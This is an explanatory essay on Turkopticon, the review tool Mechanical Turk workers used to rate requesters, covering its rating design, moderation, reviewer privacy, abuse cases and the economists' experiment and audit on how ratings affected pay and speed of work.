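In the 2016 community survey, some users said that the 1–5 scale caused conflict. The founders then launched a trial version called Turkopticon 2. Turkopticon told users that the new version was mainly meant to stop reviewers from fighting over the fairness and pay scores and to give moderators less to do. A volunteer called Kai, who published software under the name feihtality, did most of the programming.

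The new version adopted much of the 2015 draft, as the code feihtality published in *turkoptiscript* shows. It still summarised reviews by requester, but the panel beside the requester's name no longer showed any of the four 1–5 scores.

| Old score | Questions in the 2015 draft | Shown in Turkopticon 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generosity | What did the task pay, and how long did it take? | Pay per hour |
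| Promptness | How long did the requester take to decide? | Days pending |
| Fairness | Did the requester reject the work? Was that fair? | Number of rejections |
| Communicativity | Did you contact the requester? Were you satisfied with the reply? | Percentage for response, with the number of answers |
| None | Was the task broken, deceptive or against Amazon's terms? | Number of reports of broken tasks and of breaches of terms |
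| None | None | Percentage who recommend the requester |

The panel gave each figure twice, once for the last 90 days and once for all time. Silberman and Irani describe requesters who began as favourites with workers and then cut pay as they grew. The recent figures were useful because an average over several years would hide that change. They would also benefit a new requester who made a bad mistake and then fixed it, because the mistake would drop out after 90 days.

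The pay rate was the reported pay divided by the reported time, with no deduction for rejected work. In the invented example, workers would have seen $2.00 an hour for A and $7.50 for B. These rates are far more useful than two identical 4s, but they overstate what people took home. Rejections appeared as a count, without the number of reviews. Ten rejections looked the same whether they came from 12 reviews or 1,200, so a big requester with a good record could look worse than a small one that rejected nearly everybody. The script already showed the number of answers next to the response and recommendation figures, so adding the number of reviews next to rejections would probably have been easy.

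The founders left the old site running and said they would switch to the new one if enough workers began using it. That evidently did not happen, because in the summer of 2020 the workers who had taken over the project were still improving the old site. They dropped the generosity score and asked reviewers to choose an hourly pay bracket. Turkopticon's *New Pay buckets for Reviews* explains that workers were "spread across the globe" and judged pay by different standards. The change began as a month's trial. Nearly a month later, the newsletter reported that most users seemed to like it, which is a loose measure of success, but the brackets stayed.

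Brackets work quite well for rating pay because a reviewer who is not sure whether a task took three minutes or four can usually still pick the right one, and reviewers don't have to agree on what counts as generous. Requesters A and B would be in widely separated brackets. The switch to brackets went less smoothly. Once a requester had one review with a pay bracket, workers saw the bracket instead of the old generosity average, so one new review could displace years of earlier scores.

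Despite all these plans, reviewers were still rating the other three scores, communicativity, fairness and promptness, when Turkopticon (2023) updated its guide for users. It is odd that promptness remained a score, because the number of days a requester took to pay is about the easiest fact for a worker to report. People fought over the pay score most, which may be why the organisers changed it first. The organisers also had little money and few programmers. In their 2014 article, the founders wrote that they kept the tool minimal "because we can maintain minimal on a small budget", and a full set of new questions would have needed a lot more upkeep than one new field.

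### What workers built around it

Turkers wrote most of the special software they relied on, and some of it kept Turkopticon going or showed its ratings in places the founders had not thought of. For years Turkopticon ran on a shared server that the founders paid for themselves. As more people used the site, the hosting company limited its computing power, and it slowed down. In 2013 the founders discovered that a Turker called Miku had been running a copy of the site for times when the original was too slow, and that many other Turkers already knew about it.

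Another Turker, Tjololo, wrote Great HIT Export, which turned a task into a ready-made forum post that included the requester's Turkopticon ratings. Forum members could use the ratings without leaving the forum, where they knew and trusted the other people. The person posting could display the ratings as rows of radiation symbols or hammers and sickles. By 2016 four other versions were circulating, one with the Turkopticon ratings removed.

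Tjololo also combined the exporter with HIT Scraper, a script that read as many pages of Amazon's task list as the worker wanted and compactly displayed only the tasks that met her criteria. It could hide requesters she never wanted to work for. The description of *2002 hit scraper with export* on Greasy Fork says the exporter was added "CUZ IT'S MORE CONVENIENT". Each exported post gave the task's price, time limit and entry requirements, the requester's ratings and number of reviews, and a link for adding a review. Workers posted hundreds of these in their forums' daily threads, some of which passed 1,000 messages in 24 hours. A later version, feihtality's *HIT Scraper WITH EXPORT* (2015), reached about 55,000 installations, and its author later wrote most of Turkopticon 2.

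Because of these scripts, the figure of 20,000 monthly visitors to the website undercounts the people who used its reviews. A worker could see a requester's ratings in a forum thread every day without visiting Turkopticon.

The scripts could read the ratings because the founders had left the server open to other people's software. Anyone could send it a list of requester identifiers and get back the average scores, the number of reviews and the number of reported breaches of Amazon's terms. Users did not need permission, but Turkopticon asked anyone who planned to rely on the service to get in touch, so that the developers could warn them before changing anything. When the organisers introduced pay brackets in 2020, some of the other scripts had problems for the first 24 hours, and the organisers apologised to users in the newsletter.

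## Protecting reviewers, checking reviews and handling abuse

A worker who posted a bad review was often criticising a requester who could still reject any work he had not yet decided on, or block her from future tasks. Irani and Silberman expected workers to fear retaliation, and when they asked on the forums, at least some workers said they did. Reviews with no names at all would have been safest for reviewers, but readers could not then have told a worker's honest praise from praise that a requester had written about himself.

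Requesters had an obvious reason to write such praise, and anyone with a working email address could open an account. The founders could not check that a reviewer had worked for the requester, or was a worker at all. Most ways of checking would also have made reviewers easier to identify.

### What a review gave away

The founders compromised by signing each review with a partly hidden email address, such as "devo...@g...". The address linked to a page listing all of that person's reviews. Readers could give more weight to someone who had written forty reviews, some positive and some negative, than to an account whose only review praised a requester.

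Partly hiding a reviewer's email address protected her less than it seemed to. When a worker used Amazon's contact form, the requester received her name and email address, so a requester with fifty complaints in his inbox might find only one from an address beginning "devo". The example in Turkopticon's 2023 guide shows just the first letter, which is much harder to match. The content of a review could also identify its author. Turkopticon let workers post emails from requesters because it considered them business messages from people with power over workers' pay. A requester who had written a particular reply to one worker would know who had posted it, and could then read all her other reviews.

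Later the founders let workers choose screen names. A worker could use her forum name, which carried her reputation, or pick one that nobody would connect with her. She could not change the name later, and Turkopticon's *Rules* (2021) allowed only one account per person. Readers had to log in to see reviews, and Turkopticon required anyone who reused them elsewhere to make sure that nobody could identify the reviewers. But requesters could pick screen names too, so none of this helped to show that a reviewer was a worker.

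### How moderation worked

Irani and Silberman write that they ran the tool unmoderated for two years, but they probably meant that nobody had the regular job of checking reviews. Silberman (2015) recalls in *Human-Centered Computing and the Future of Work* that in the month of the launch, the two of them hastily built a basic way to flag and hide suspected self-reviews.

As self-reviews and profanity increased, Turkopticon's operators recruited moderators. They emailed invitations to the people who had written the most reviews, and posted the names of those who accepted on a widely read worker forum. They left the list up for a week, and nobody objected.

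A review then went through these steps:

1. A user who thought a review broke the rules flagged it and explained why.
2. A moderator read the review and the explanation. If the moderator agreed, he or she added a second flag.
3. The site hid the review and left its scores out of the averages that workers saw beside the requester's name.

Ordinary users could not hide a review, however many of them flagged it, unless a moderator flagged it too. Turkopticon told users that "bogus review" was not a useful explanation for a flag, and that they should not flag a review just because their own experience had been different.

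Prolific reviewers made good moderators in some ways. They belonged to other workers' forums, so they often knew whether a reviewer was believable. They could also vouch for the founders when a bug or a confusing feature made users suspicious. But a week without objections on one forum is weak evidence that workers in general approved. One new reviewer, angry after a moderator hid a review, complained to the founders of a "caste system". Silberman himself called the arrangement a "hierarchy of powers" that moderation had unfortunately made necessary.

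The founders had considered letting all users decide together, as the technology news site Slashdot did with comments. They rejected the idea because workers and requesters, who had opposed interests, could both use Turkopticon. A requester could open several accounts and flag every bad review he had received, or post a task on Mechanical Turk that paid workers to vote the reviews down. At five cents a vote, a hundred votes would have cost him $5 plus Amazon's fee. Under the two-flag rule, a hundred paid flags would only have brought the review to a moderator's attention.

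The rule did not cover the comments that users could post under a review. Users could not flag comments, and moderators had no button to hide them. After a few people posted racist and sexist abuse in comments, the founders switched off commenting for new accounts. Workers then had to ask for permission to comment, and an administrator looked at each request by hand. By 2023 only people with this permission could flag reviews, so newcomers could no longer flag them.

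### Checking that a reviewer was a worker

To catch requesters reviewing themselves, moderators looked at a reviewer's email address and past reviews and sometimes wrote to the reviewer. Turkopticon told users that self-reviews happened but were rare. But moderators could count only the ones they caught, and a requester who used a separate email address and reviewed a few other requesters first would have looked much like a worker.

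In the summer of 2014, a group of economists showed how easy it was to post fake reviews. They opened dozens of requester accounts on Mechanical Turk and dozens of reviewer accounts on Turkopticon, then gave their requesters good or bad reviews to see how this affected their ability to get work done. Workers eventually figured out what was happening and listed the accounts, which took hours they could have spent earning. Some stopped working because they no longer knew which reviews to trust. These requesters were fairly conspicuous because they all posted identical tasks. Workers would have had a much harder time spotting a single requester with good reviews from two or three fake accounts.

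Another project had a better way of checking. Dynamo was a website where Turkers planned joint campaigns, and its builders needed to keep requesters out without learning who the workers were. One worker suspected that Amazon would use a subpoena, a legal order to hand over records, to find out whom to suspend. According to Salehi, Irani and colleagues, in *We Are Dynamo*, registration worked like this:

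1. The team posted a paid task on Mechanical Turk that was open only to people with more than 100 approved tasks.
2. A worker who accepted it received a code that she could use once to open an account on Dynamo.
3. She picked a randomly generated screen name of an adjective and an animal, such as "light_dragonfly", and could keep generating names until she found one she liked.
4. The team kept no record of which worker had opened which account.

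A requester who wanted to sneak in would have needed a worker account and 100 approved tasks, or a worker willing to share her code. On a review site, that would have made it much harder to invent reviewers. It would also have shut out beginners, who had the most to lose from a rejection and so had good reason to write reviews. Workers still had to trust the team not to keep records, because Mechanical Turk showed requesters the identifier of each worker who submitted a task.

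The code also could not show which requesters a worker had done tasks for, so someone with a Dynamo account could have reviewed a requester she had never worked for. Amazon had that information and could in principle have given each worker a token showing that its holder had done a task for a particular requester, without naming the worker.

Turkopticon's users were interested in copying Dynamo's method, but the founders had not yet adopted it by November 2015, when Ali Alkhatib, one of Dynamo's developers, told them that Amazon had disabled it. The founders do not report why. An outside group can use a platform's own tools to check workers, but the platform can stop this at any time, so a review site that relies on such a check needs a backup.

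The later tool TurkerView took a different approach when a worker wanted a rejection overturned. It gave her Amazon identifier to the requester, who couldn't reverse the decision without knowing which worker and task it concerned. It hid her TurkerView account so that he couldn't link the complaint to her other activity there. This suits a private complaint better than a public review, because the requester can check the complaint against his own records but other workers can't.

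### Workers who misused reviews

In October 2012 a worker gave a requester, a graduate student, 1 out of 5 for fairness and warned in capital letters that the student would block people and get their accounts suspended. Academics often blocked workers to stop them from taking the same survey twice, without realising that Amazon might then email those workers to warn that several blocks could lead to suspension. Silberman and Irani describe this as a common misunderstanding between new academic requesters and workers, who had good reason to panic at such an email.

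Seven months later another worker added a comment calling the student a scammer. The worker listed the student's name, his university, the email address he used for payments and his account numbers with several marketing schemes, and urged people to report him to the companies involved. The student replied that the post was defamatory, asked for its removal and promised to work on raising his pay. He then wrote to the founders that he was receiving threatening emails and messages on social networks, sometimes dozens a day, and that he was working with his university to change his email address. After a month of correspondence the founders blanked out the comment, which they had never done to anyone's comment before.

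The comment stayed up for a month, which is a long time when it was bringing someone dozens of threats a day. The founders were reasonably wary of censoring workers, since requesters regularly asked them to. But they could have hidden the personal details at once and discussed the rest of the comment later.

In another case, a worker criticised a company's policies and posted its founder's name and home address, taken from the public registration record for the company's website. An employee asked Turkopticon to remove the name and address. Turkopticon had no rule against posting details that anyone could find with a search engine, and Silberman and Irani refused after consulting the moderators. Silberman replied that the real problem seemed to be how the company treated workers. He sympathised with both sides, but after several long emails he lost hope of achieving anything and stopped replying.

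Those two complaints are separate, and a founder has a right not to have strangers at the door even if the company treats workers badly. Turkopticon's later rules mostly reflect this. Reviewers may post a requester's business address, but should generally leave out home addresses, personal phone numbers and social media profiles unless the details appeared in the task itself. But the 2023 guide did not guarantee that moderators would remove personal information when a requester asked.

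Some workers also used reviews for blackmail. They submitted work that both sides knew was bad and threatened to post a bad review unless the requester paid. Silberman and Irani received reports that this sometimes succeeded, though they do not say how often. If a worker wants $2 for twenty useless answers, paying her costs the requester less than arguing, and much less than a review that puts off good workers. Moderators could not settle these disputes from the review alone, because they had not seen the work. Reviewers could also edit their reviews at any time, which let workers correct the record once a requester had paid them, but also let dishonest workers offer to change a bad review for money.

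### Threats against workers and operators

Hiding an email address did not always keep a worker safe. In *Tech Workers in Solidarity with Turkers*, Stanley, a Turker who was one of Turkopticon's lead organisers, describes a Turker who left a requester bad reviews and complained to the ethics board at the requester's institution. The requester found the worker's real name and threatened to send the local authorities after her for harassment. Stanley does not explain how the requester found the name, but an ethics complaint may well be harder to make anonymously than a review.

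Workers also feared Amazon, which could suspend their accounts. Rochelle LaPlante, who moderated a Turkers' forum, says in Brewminate's *As 9 to 5 Jobs Vanish, Look Who's Reinventing the Working World* that Amazon permanently suspended at least one person who had spoken publicly about conditions. According to Stanley, Amazon did not give reasons for suspensions, so it was hard to prove that speaking out had caused one. US law forbids employers to retaliate against employees for speaking out about conditions, but Turkers had agreed that they were independent contractors. LaPlante also faced pressure from other workers, who worried that requesters would leave if the site's poor treatment of workers became known.

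Requesters also threatened the founders. Silberman writes that these threats, rather than workers harassing requesters, accounted for most of the founders' difficult dealings with requesters. The university in San Diego that hosted the server also received a few formal complaints at its institutional review board, the committee that checks the ethics of research on people. One came from an academic whose reviews were appearing in Google searches for their name. Turkopticon's own pages required a login and stayed out of Google, but a worker trying to help had made a backup copy of the site that was open to anyone, and this exposed the reviews.

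They also received a copyright notice in French. A worker had pasted part of a task into a review, and the sender claimed that the text contained clients' names protected by French intellectual property law. According to Silberman, the founders guessed that the task was part of an effort to push news of a scandal down the search results, but they were not sure. They consulted a law professor and left the review up.

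In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents people from suing a website over what its users write, which has given operators of review sites strong protection against defamation claims. It does not protect the users, so a requester can still sue a reviewer over a false and damaging statement of fact. Saying that a requester pays badly is mostly an opinion, but calling one a scammer may be a statement of fact. Section 230 also does not cover copyright claims or bind courts in other countries, so the founders were right to take the French notice seriously. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed repealing or narrowing the law, so anyone starting a review site should check its current state.

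A requester who wants to sue an anonymous reviewer may ask a court to make the site hand over the reviewer's details. This is a good reason for operators to collect little data and delete it early, since they can't hand over what they don't have. But Turkopticon's moderators used email addresses and old records to catch requesters who reviewed themselves, so deleting this data would have made fake reviews harder to find.

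### When the ratings were unfair to requesters

One requester told Silberman and Irani that a bad reputation on Turkopticon made it effectively impossible to attract workers who would do good work. They concede that requesters may have gotten bad reputations too easily, because a technical fault could bring a string of bad reviews if the requester did not fix it quickly. In a 2013 interview with the German trade union IG Metall, Silberman said that workers sometimes abused the system and that the operators "could do a better job" of stopping them.

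Suppose a new requester posts a form with a broken button, and six workers who lose time on it each give him 1 for fairness. He fixes the button and apologises, and every later reviewer gives him 5. He needs 18 of these later reviews to bring his average up to 4, but the average requester on the site had about seven reviews in total. Meanwhile, his low score puts off workers who might have reviewed him. Turkers faced much the same problem when an early mass rejection wrecked their approval ratings, although requesters could at least reply to their critics.

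To reply to a review, a requester emailed Turkopticon for permission to comment. If he did not want to wait, he could post a review of himself with every score left as "N/A", which did not change his average. Turkopticon would not delete a review for him, or even for its author unless it was an accidental duplicate, because workers might suspect the operators of removing reviews to please requesters. This is a strong argument, since the site had little besides workers' trust to keep it going, but it meant that an author who knew a review was wrong could only edit it.

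Some requesters received bad reviews meant for others because requesters could have the same name, and workers who searched by name sometimes reviewed the wrong one. In 2014, at workers' request, the founders made the search page show a warning when the results included more than one requester.

Workers suggested deleting old reviews when a requester's account had passed to new managers, or when a beginner had made a serious mistake but corrected it quickly. Both suggestions are fair, but a requester with a terrible record could falsely claim to be under new management, and volunteer moderators had no way to check. Moderators would also have had to decide which requesters deserved a second chance, which would have raised the suspicion that the ban on deletions was meant to prevent.

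Old reviews could instead drop out automatically, as they did from Turkopticon 2's 90-day figures. Nobody would have to judge anyone, but a requester who rejects a large batch of good work could stop posting for three months and come back with clean recent figures. Many small requesters would have no recent reviews. Showing all-time figures as well would solve most of these problems, but workers would have more numbers to read before accepting a ten-cent task.

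Silberman and Irani also proposed a change to help requesters whom reviewers had wrongly accused of breaking Amazon's terms. An accusation would no longer belong to one reviewer, and experienced workers would have more say in whether it stood. This would probably have made accusations more accurate, but it would also have given more power to the established users whose power over newcomers had already prompted the complaint about a caste system.

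## Measuring whether the ratings changed pay and behaviour

Turkopticon's ratings could raise pay in two ways. Workers could use them to find requesters who already paid well, or requesters could treat workers better for fear of a bad rating. There is good evidence that the ratings helped workers choose requesters, but very little that they changed how requesters behaved.

Most of the evidence comes from Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov, the economists who posted fake reviews in the summer of 2014. Their paper *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (2020) reports an experiment on how fast workers came to requesters with different ratings, an audit of what rated requesters paid, and an analysis of the times when Turkopticon's server failed. The experiment and the audit had already appeared in a 2015 working paper with the same title, which is the source of the two figures in Silberman and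 Irani's 2016 summary. Compared with badly rated requesters, well-rated ones paid effective wages about 40% higher and attracted workers at nearly twice the rate. Nothing in the research shows that Turkopticon itself raised pay by 40%.

### How fast workers came

The economists opened 36 requester accounts under invented names such as Mark Kelly and Joseph Warren. They gave 12 accounts good reviews on Turkopticon, gave 12 bad reviews, and left 12 unrated. Each rated account had 8 to 12 reviews, sampled from real ones. An assistant who saw only the text could tell whether the requester was meant to be good or bad in 285 of 288 cases.

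All 36 accounts then offered the same job, which paid 20 cents for typing in the alcoholic items from a picture of a grocery receipt. The accounts took turns for 72 hours, one per hour, and each posted more tasks than workers could finish in its hour. Over the three days, each hour of the day went once to a well-rated requester, once to a badly rated one and once to an unrated one, so that busy times of day could not favour any group.

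The table gives the number of tasks workers submitted for every one they submitted to a badly rated requester.

| Period | Tasks submitted | Badly rated | Unrated | Well rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 72 hours | 1,641 | 1 | 1.50 | 2.05 |
| First 60 hours, adjusted for day and hour | 1,313 | 1 | 1.36 | 1.84 |
| First day only | 695 | 1 | 2.14 | 4.10 |
| Noon to 6 p.m. on all three days | 415 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.10 |

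The economists prefer the estimate in the second row because workers exposed the experiment on the last afternoon. By that estimate, well-rated requesters got work 84% faster than badly rated ones and about 35% faster than unrated ones. The paper's introduction gives the second figure as about 50%, probably by mistake, since 50% is how much faster unrated requesters got work than badly rated ones in the first row.

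Because the economists decided who got which rating, and the job, the price and the timing were otherwise alike, the ratings must have caused the difference. This is the strongest evidence that workers acted on Turkopticon's reviews. The size of the effect is much less certain, because there were only 72 hourly slots and a single event could move the figures. At 7 p.m. on the first day, a worker recommended the task on Reddit and mentioned its excellent Turkopticon rating. A well-rated requester was posting at that hour, and another took over at eight. The recommendation was partly a result of the rating, but without it the well-rated requesters' lead on the first day might have been much smaller. They had hardly any lead in the afternoons.

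The bad ratings were also unusually low, with every reviewer giving those requesters 1 out of 5 on everything they rated. Only 1.1% of real requesters with 8 to 12 reviews had a record that poor, while 41.5% met the economists' definition of good. An ordinary bad requester, with a few 3s among the 1s, probably lost fewer workers.

The economists also asked 100 workers how they decided whether to work for an unfamiliar requester, and 55 mentioned Turkopticon without prompting. If those 55 had all avoided badly rated requesters and the other 45 had ignored ratings, well-rated requesters would have received about 2.2 times as many submissions as badly rated ones. The measured lead was slightly smaller, so it looks as though most people who used Turkopticon heeded a terrible rating. Requesters with terrible ratings still got their work done, but it took roughly twice as long.

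The badly rated requester did not get worse work either. In all three groups, between 61% and 63% of submissions had no errors. This seems to conflict with what another requester told the founders, that a bad reputation had made it effectively impossible to attract people who would do good work. His tasks may have been harder than copying beer prices off a receipt, and experienced workers make more difference on harder tasks.

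Benson and colleagues also estimate how much more a badly rated requester would have had to pay to attract workers as fast as a well-rated one. An earlier study had estimated that raising pay by 10% on Mechanical Turk brought in about 4.3% more workers. At that rate, the badly rated requester would have had to offer 59 cents to match a well-rated one offering 20 cents. A later estimate was only 0.6% more workers for a 10% raise, which increases the 59 cents to about $3. Both calculations apply an estimate to pay increases far larger than ordinary ones, so the difference in how fast workers arrived is the more reliable result.

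### What the experiment cost workers

Silberman and Irani, Turkopticon's founders, call the experiment "ethically fraught but instructive". One of the economists had emailed them beforehand to discuss possible studies. They replied that Turkopticon was not available for experimental manipulation, but pointed out that the average ratings were open to anyone and offered to supply anonymised individual reviews if Turkers did not object. The correspondence lapsed, and the founders next came across the project when workers reported a wave of suspicious accounts.

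Some workers thought somebody was attacking the whole site. Workers who stopped because they could not tell which reviews were real were in the same position as if Turkopticon had gone down. The invented requesters also behaved like bad ones, since the economists answered no messages and paid nobody until the experiment was over. The economists then paid everyone and apologised. Two Turkopticon moderators complained to the ethics board at the economists' university, which had approved the experiment. The founders knew of no formal action by the board afterwards. Some workers also said that the finding was obvious, or that the experiment was worthless as research because people had seen through it.

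Existing reviews cannot separate the effect of a rating from the effect of whatever earned it, because a requester with good ratings usually also has good tasks. That difficulty does not excuse the economists for going ahead after the people who ran the site had said no. The published paper itself describes deliberately shutting down Turkopticon as unethical, and for some workers the fake reviews were equivalent to a shutdown. An experiment among volunteers who agreed to have ratings hidden from them on some tasks would have taken longer to arrange, but it would have left everybody else's information alone.

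Leaving out the last 12 hours deals reasonably well with the workers' complaint about validity, but it cannot remove the effect of earlier suspicions that workers did not post. Well-rated requesters' lead shrank after the first day, as one would expect if some workers had begun to recognise the same receipts under different names. Workers could submit again in a later hour, and 45% of submissions came from someone who had already done the task. Counting only each worker's first submission raises well-rated requesters' lead over badly rated ones in the first 60 hours from 1.84 times to 2.49 times.

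### What rated requesters paid

For the audit, the economists had research assistants do tasks as workers. One assistant, who could see Turkopticon's ratings, searched the task list for a well-rated, a badly rated or an unrated requester, in random order. Well-rated requesters had every score above 3, and badly rated ones had every score below 3 and a pay score below 2. The first assistant passed each task to a second, who was told to do every task diligently. The second assistant had no access to the ratings, because someone who expects a requester to cheat may do sloppier work and so cause the rejection. Software recorded when the requester paid or rejected the work.

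| | Well rated | Unrated | Badly rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks submitted | 223 | 164 | 211 |
| Rejected | 3 (1.3%) | 7 (4.3%) | 15 (7.1%) |
| Average days to a decision | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Average price posted per task | $0.28 | $0.16 | $0.28 |
| Average hourly pay after rejections | $2.83 | $1.96 | $1.99 |

Well-rated and badly rated requesters advertised the same price, so workers could not have told them apart from the task list alone. But a typical task took about five minutes for a well-rated requester and nearly ten for a badly rated one. The extra time accounted for about 80% of the gap in hourly pay, and rejections accounted for the rest. The hourly figures leave out the effect of rejections on workers' approval ratings. They also leave out some tasks from badly rated requesters that were too broken to submit, so the true gap was probably wider.

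There were few rejections, but 15 from badly rated requesters against three from well-rated ones is enough to be confident that the badly rated ones rejected more work. Unrated requesters had 7 rejections out of 164 and badly rated ones had 15 out of 211, which is not enough to show that unrated requesters were any better. Hourly pay was also practically identical for these two groups, so workers were right to be wary of a requester nobody had reviewed.

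The audit found that Turkopticon's average ratings separated better requesters from worse ones, even though anyone could post anything and reviewers disagreed about what a 4 meant. But the audit cannot show that the ratings caused the better pay. Reviewers gave high scores to requesters who paid well, and those requesters might have paid the same if Turkopticon had never existed. To show that ratings raised pay, someone would need to know what the same requesters paid before they were rated.

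The 40% is also what one worker could gain by following the ratings, but not everyone could gain that much at once. Suppose requesters post 1,000 hours of work a day at $2.83 an hour and 2,000 hours at $1.99. Workers who check the ratings get to the better-paid work first. But if all 3,000 hours get done, requesters pay $6,810 in total, an average of $2.27 an hour, however many workers have the extension. The average rises only if workers leave the bad tasks undone and use the time for something better, or if requesters improve their offers.

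Even when working only for well-rated requesters, the assistant earned $2.83 an hour, about 39% of the US federal minimum wage. An experienced Turker would have earned more, because she would have repeated tasks she was fast at, while the assistant did only one task for each requester. The economists also left out tasks reserved for Masters.

### When the site went down

Turkopticon's server failed seven times in about a year, for ten and a half hours on average. Benson and colleagues matched these outages with records from a program that scanned Mechanical Turk's task list every few minutes, which showed how fast workers used up each batch. They compared the outages with the two weeks on either side. Since nobody chose when the server would fail, any change in where workers went should be due to losing the ratings.

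Overall, workers completed very slightly more paid work during the outages, possibly because they were not spending time reading and writing reviews. Well-rated requesters lost workers if they rarely posted. They gained some if they posted all the time, presumably because workers who could not look anyone up chose names they knew. Badly rated requesters were hardly affected.

This is good evidence that Turkopticon helped small, decent requesters, who had no other way to show that they paid. It supports Lukas Biewald's view that reviews would reward good requesters. It also suggests that ratings eased the problem Panos Ipeirotis described in 2010, that good workers avoided every requester they did not know.

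The result for badly rated requesters is harder to reconcile with the experiment, in which an unrated requester attracted 36% more work than a badly rated one. When the server is down, every requester looks unrated, so the badly rated ones should have gained workers. Benson and colleagues suggest that these requesters were relying entirely on people who never looked at Turkopticon. Workers who could no longer see warnings may also have become more cautious about all requesters, and the experiment's bad ratings were more extreme than most real ones.

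The analysis used more than five million observations but covered only seven outages, which makes coincidence harder to rule out. The economists worried that a busy market might have caused the server failures, but posts by Turkopticon's administrators blamed other technical problems, such as software updates. Some workers could also have kept using Miku's copy of the site or the ratings in forum posts, which would make the effect of losing Turkopticon look smaller than it was. The records show only what requesters promised to pay, so they cannot show whether more workers went unpaid during the outages. The outages also could not show whether ratings changed how requesters treated workers, because no requester would change his behaviour over a website being unavailable for ten hours.

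### Whether a bad rating made requesters behave better

Benson and colleagues set out in a model when fear of a bad rating should be enough. A requester receives an answer worth *y* to him and has promised to pay *w*. If he refuses to pay, he keeps the whole of *y*, but in the model nobody works for him again. If he pays, he makes *y* − *w* on each worker and can go on doing so. He does better by paying when

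(*p* + *v* − *pv*) × (*y* − *w*) ÷ (1 − *δ*) ≥ *y*

Here *p* is the share of workers who can see the ratings, and *v* is the chance that any other worker knows the employer's record anyway, so *p* + *v* − *pv* is the share of workers who know he is honest. The last term, *δ*, is how much he cares about the future. If it is 0.9, each round of work matters to him 90% as much as the round before.

Suppose an answer is worth 10 cents, the promised payment is 6 cents, and 10% of workers would know a small requester without Turkopticon. If 55% of workers see the ratings and *δ* is 0.9, the left side comes to about 24 cents, so he pays. Without the ratings it falls to 4 cents, and he is better off keeping the 10-cent answer without paying. So ratings could in principle keep a requester honest. They would not deter someone who meant to run one survey and leave, because his *δ* is zero and paying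 is worth only about 2.4 cents to him.

The assumption that nobody works for a cheat again is the weak point. In the experiment, the worst-rated requesters still received 54 submissions for every 100 that well-rated ones received. With the same invented prices, an honest requester who collects 100 answers makes $4.00 after paying for them, while one who collects 54 and pays for none makes $5.40. That case is extreme, since the badly rated requesters in the audit rejected only about 7% of work. But it shows why a tool that half the workers use may warn its users well and still give requesters little reason to change.

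A requester could also start again under another name. Until 27 July 2014, when Amazon began to require a legal name, an address and a tax number, requesters only had to fill in a form and wait for approval. Reviewers' comments suggest they knew some requesters were opening new accounts. Requesters had reason to, because a new account with no ratings attracted more workers than an old one with terrible ratings.

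According to Silberman and Irani, requesters said that the prospect of bad reviews influenced them when they posted tasks and judged the work. These requesters knew about Turkopticon and were willing to talk to its founders, so they were probably more conscientious than most. Nobody compared their rejection rates before and after they heard of the site.

CrowdFlower's co-founder, Biewald, had expected reviews to make neglectful requesters improve, but his own company collected more low ratings than any other. Workers who sued CrowdFlower over their pay alleged that he had said publicly that it paid many workers $2 to $3 an hour. The company settled the lawsuit in July 2015.

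Bad ratings did the least harm to big requesters like CrowdFlower. A 2015 study that Silberman and Irani cite found that 10% of requesters posted 98% of the tasks. Workers often stayed with one of these requesters after it cut pay, because it offered steady work and finding a replacement took unpaid time. A rating tool could therefore improve how thousands of small requesters behaved but barely affect what most Turkers earned.

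### Pay and complaints across the whole platform

Only one comparison starts before Turkopticon's launch. Irani asked workers the Workers' Bill of Rights question in 2008 and again in the summer of 2013. The answers were so similar that Silberman and Irani thought little had changed for workers in between. On its face, this is a poor result for a tool that had been running for four and a half years.

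The 2013 answers are fairly weak evidence in either direction, though. The question was about what rights workers wanted, and a worker is likely to ask for fair treatment in much the same words whether 3% or 10% of her tasks are rejected. Many of the respondents had probably joined since 2008 and had no earlier conditions to compare with. Nobody knows what they would have written without Turkopticon. The extension had a little over 7,000 installations in 2013, so most workers on the platform were probably choosing tasks without it. The answers do rule out a change so large that workers stopped thinking of rejection and low pay as their main problems.

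Earnings records are more precise but do not go back as far. Hara, Adams, Milland and colleagues (2018), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, logged 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks. The median wage was about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than $7.25. The average requester paid over $11 an hour, but the low-paying ones posted much more of the work. This fits the concentration of tasks among a few requesters, and it is a reason for caution about the audit, which counted a requester with one task the same as a requester with 100,000.

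These records don't cover pay in the platform's last years. There is also no matching log from 2008, so we can't tell from them whether pay had risen or fallen since Turkopticon began. They do show that typical pay was still far below the minimum wage even after a good rating tool had become well known among regular workers.

### Testing a new rating tool

Turkopticon's founders could have made a much better comparison by saving some records in 2008 and choosing at random which requesters to review first. Someone launching a similar tool on another platform could do both.

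1. **Start recording about two months before launch.** Ask workers to share the requester, price, decision and waiting time for each task, and the minutes they spent, including time on searching and on tasks they gave up. Software should do the logging, but workers need to agree to it first and be able to see and delete what it collects. Save the prices that requesters post as well.
2. **Collect enough tasks.** To have a good chance of noticing a fall in rejections from 7% to 5%, a builder needs about 2,200 tasks from before the launch and as many from after it. She needs more if a handful of requesters account for most of them, because one requester's change of policy could then look like a general trend.
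3. **Check the ratings against blind work.** Once there are enough reviews, someone who cannot see them should do tasks for high-rated and low-rated requesters, as in the 2014 audit. Report the results both per requester and weighted by how much work each one posts.
4. **Draw lots among volunteers.** Give half of them the tool at launch and the rest two months later, then compare their hourly pay, counting the time spent on reading and writing reviews. If the first half earn more, check whether the second half now earn less than they did before the launch. If they do, the tool is mostly moving good tasks from one group to the other.
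5. **Draw lots among requesters too.** Publish the reviews of half of them first, tell them so, and hold back the other half's for two months. Then compare how much each half changed its pay, its rejections and its speed of payment. Ask workers before doing this, since it delays some warnings, and publish reports of outright fraud at once.

The last step tests whether ratings change how requesters behave. It probably understates the effect, because requesters in the second half may improve in anticipation of their own reviews. Two months may also be too short for a company to change how it prices work.

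The builder should write down what would count as failure before she sees any results. If high-rated requesters treat the blind worker no better than low-rated ones do, the ratings are misleading and should come down until she has fixed the form or the moderation. If volunteers with the tool earn no more than those without it, it is wasting workers' time. If it raises their pay but the requesters with published reviews change no more than the others, it is still worth running as a warning system, but its operators should stop saying that it disciplines employers and look for another way to put pressure on them.

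## Handing the project to workers and judging how much control they had

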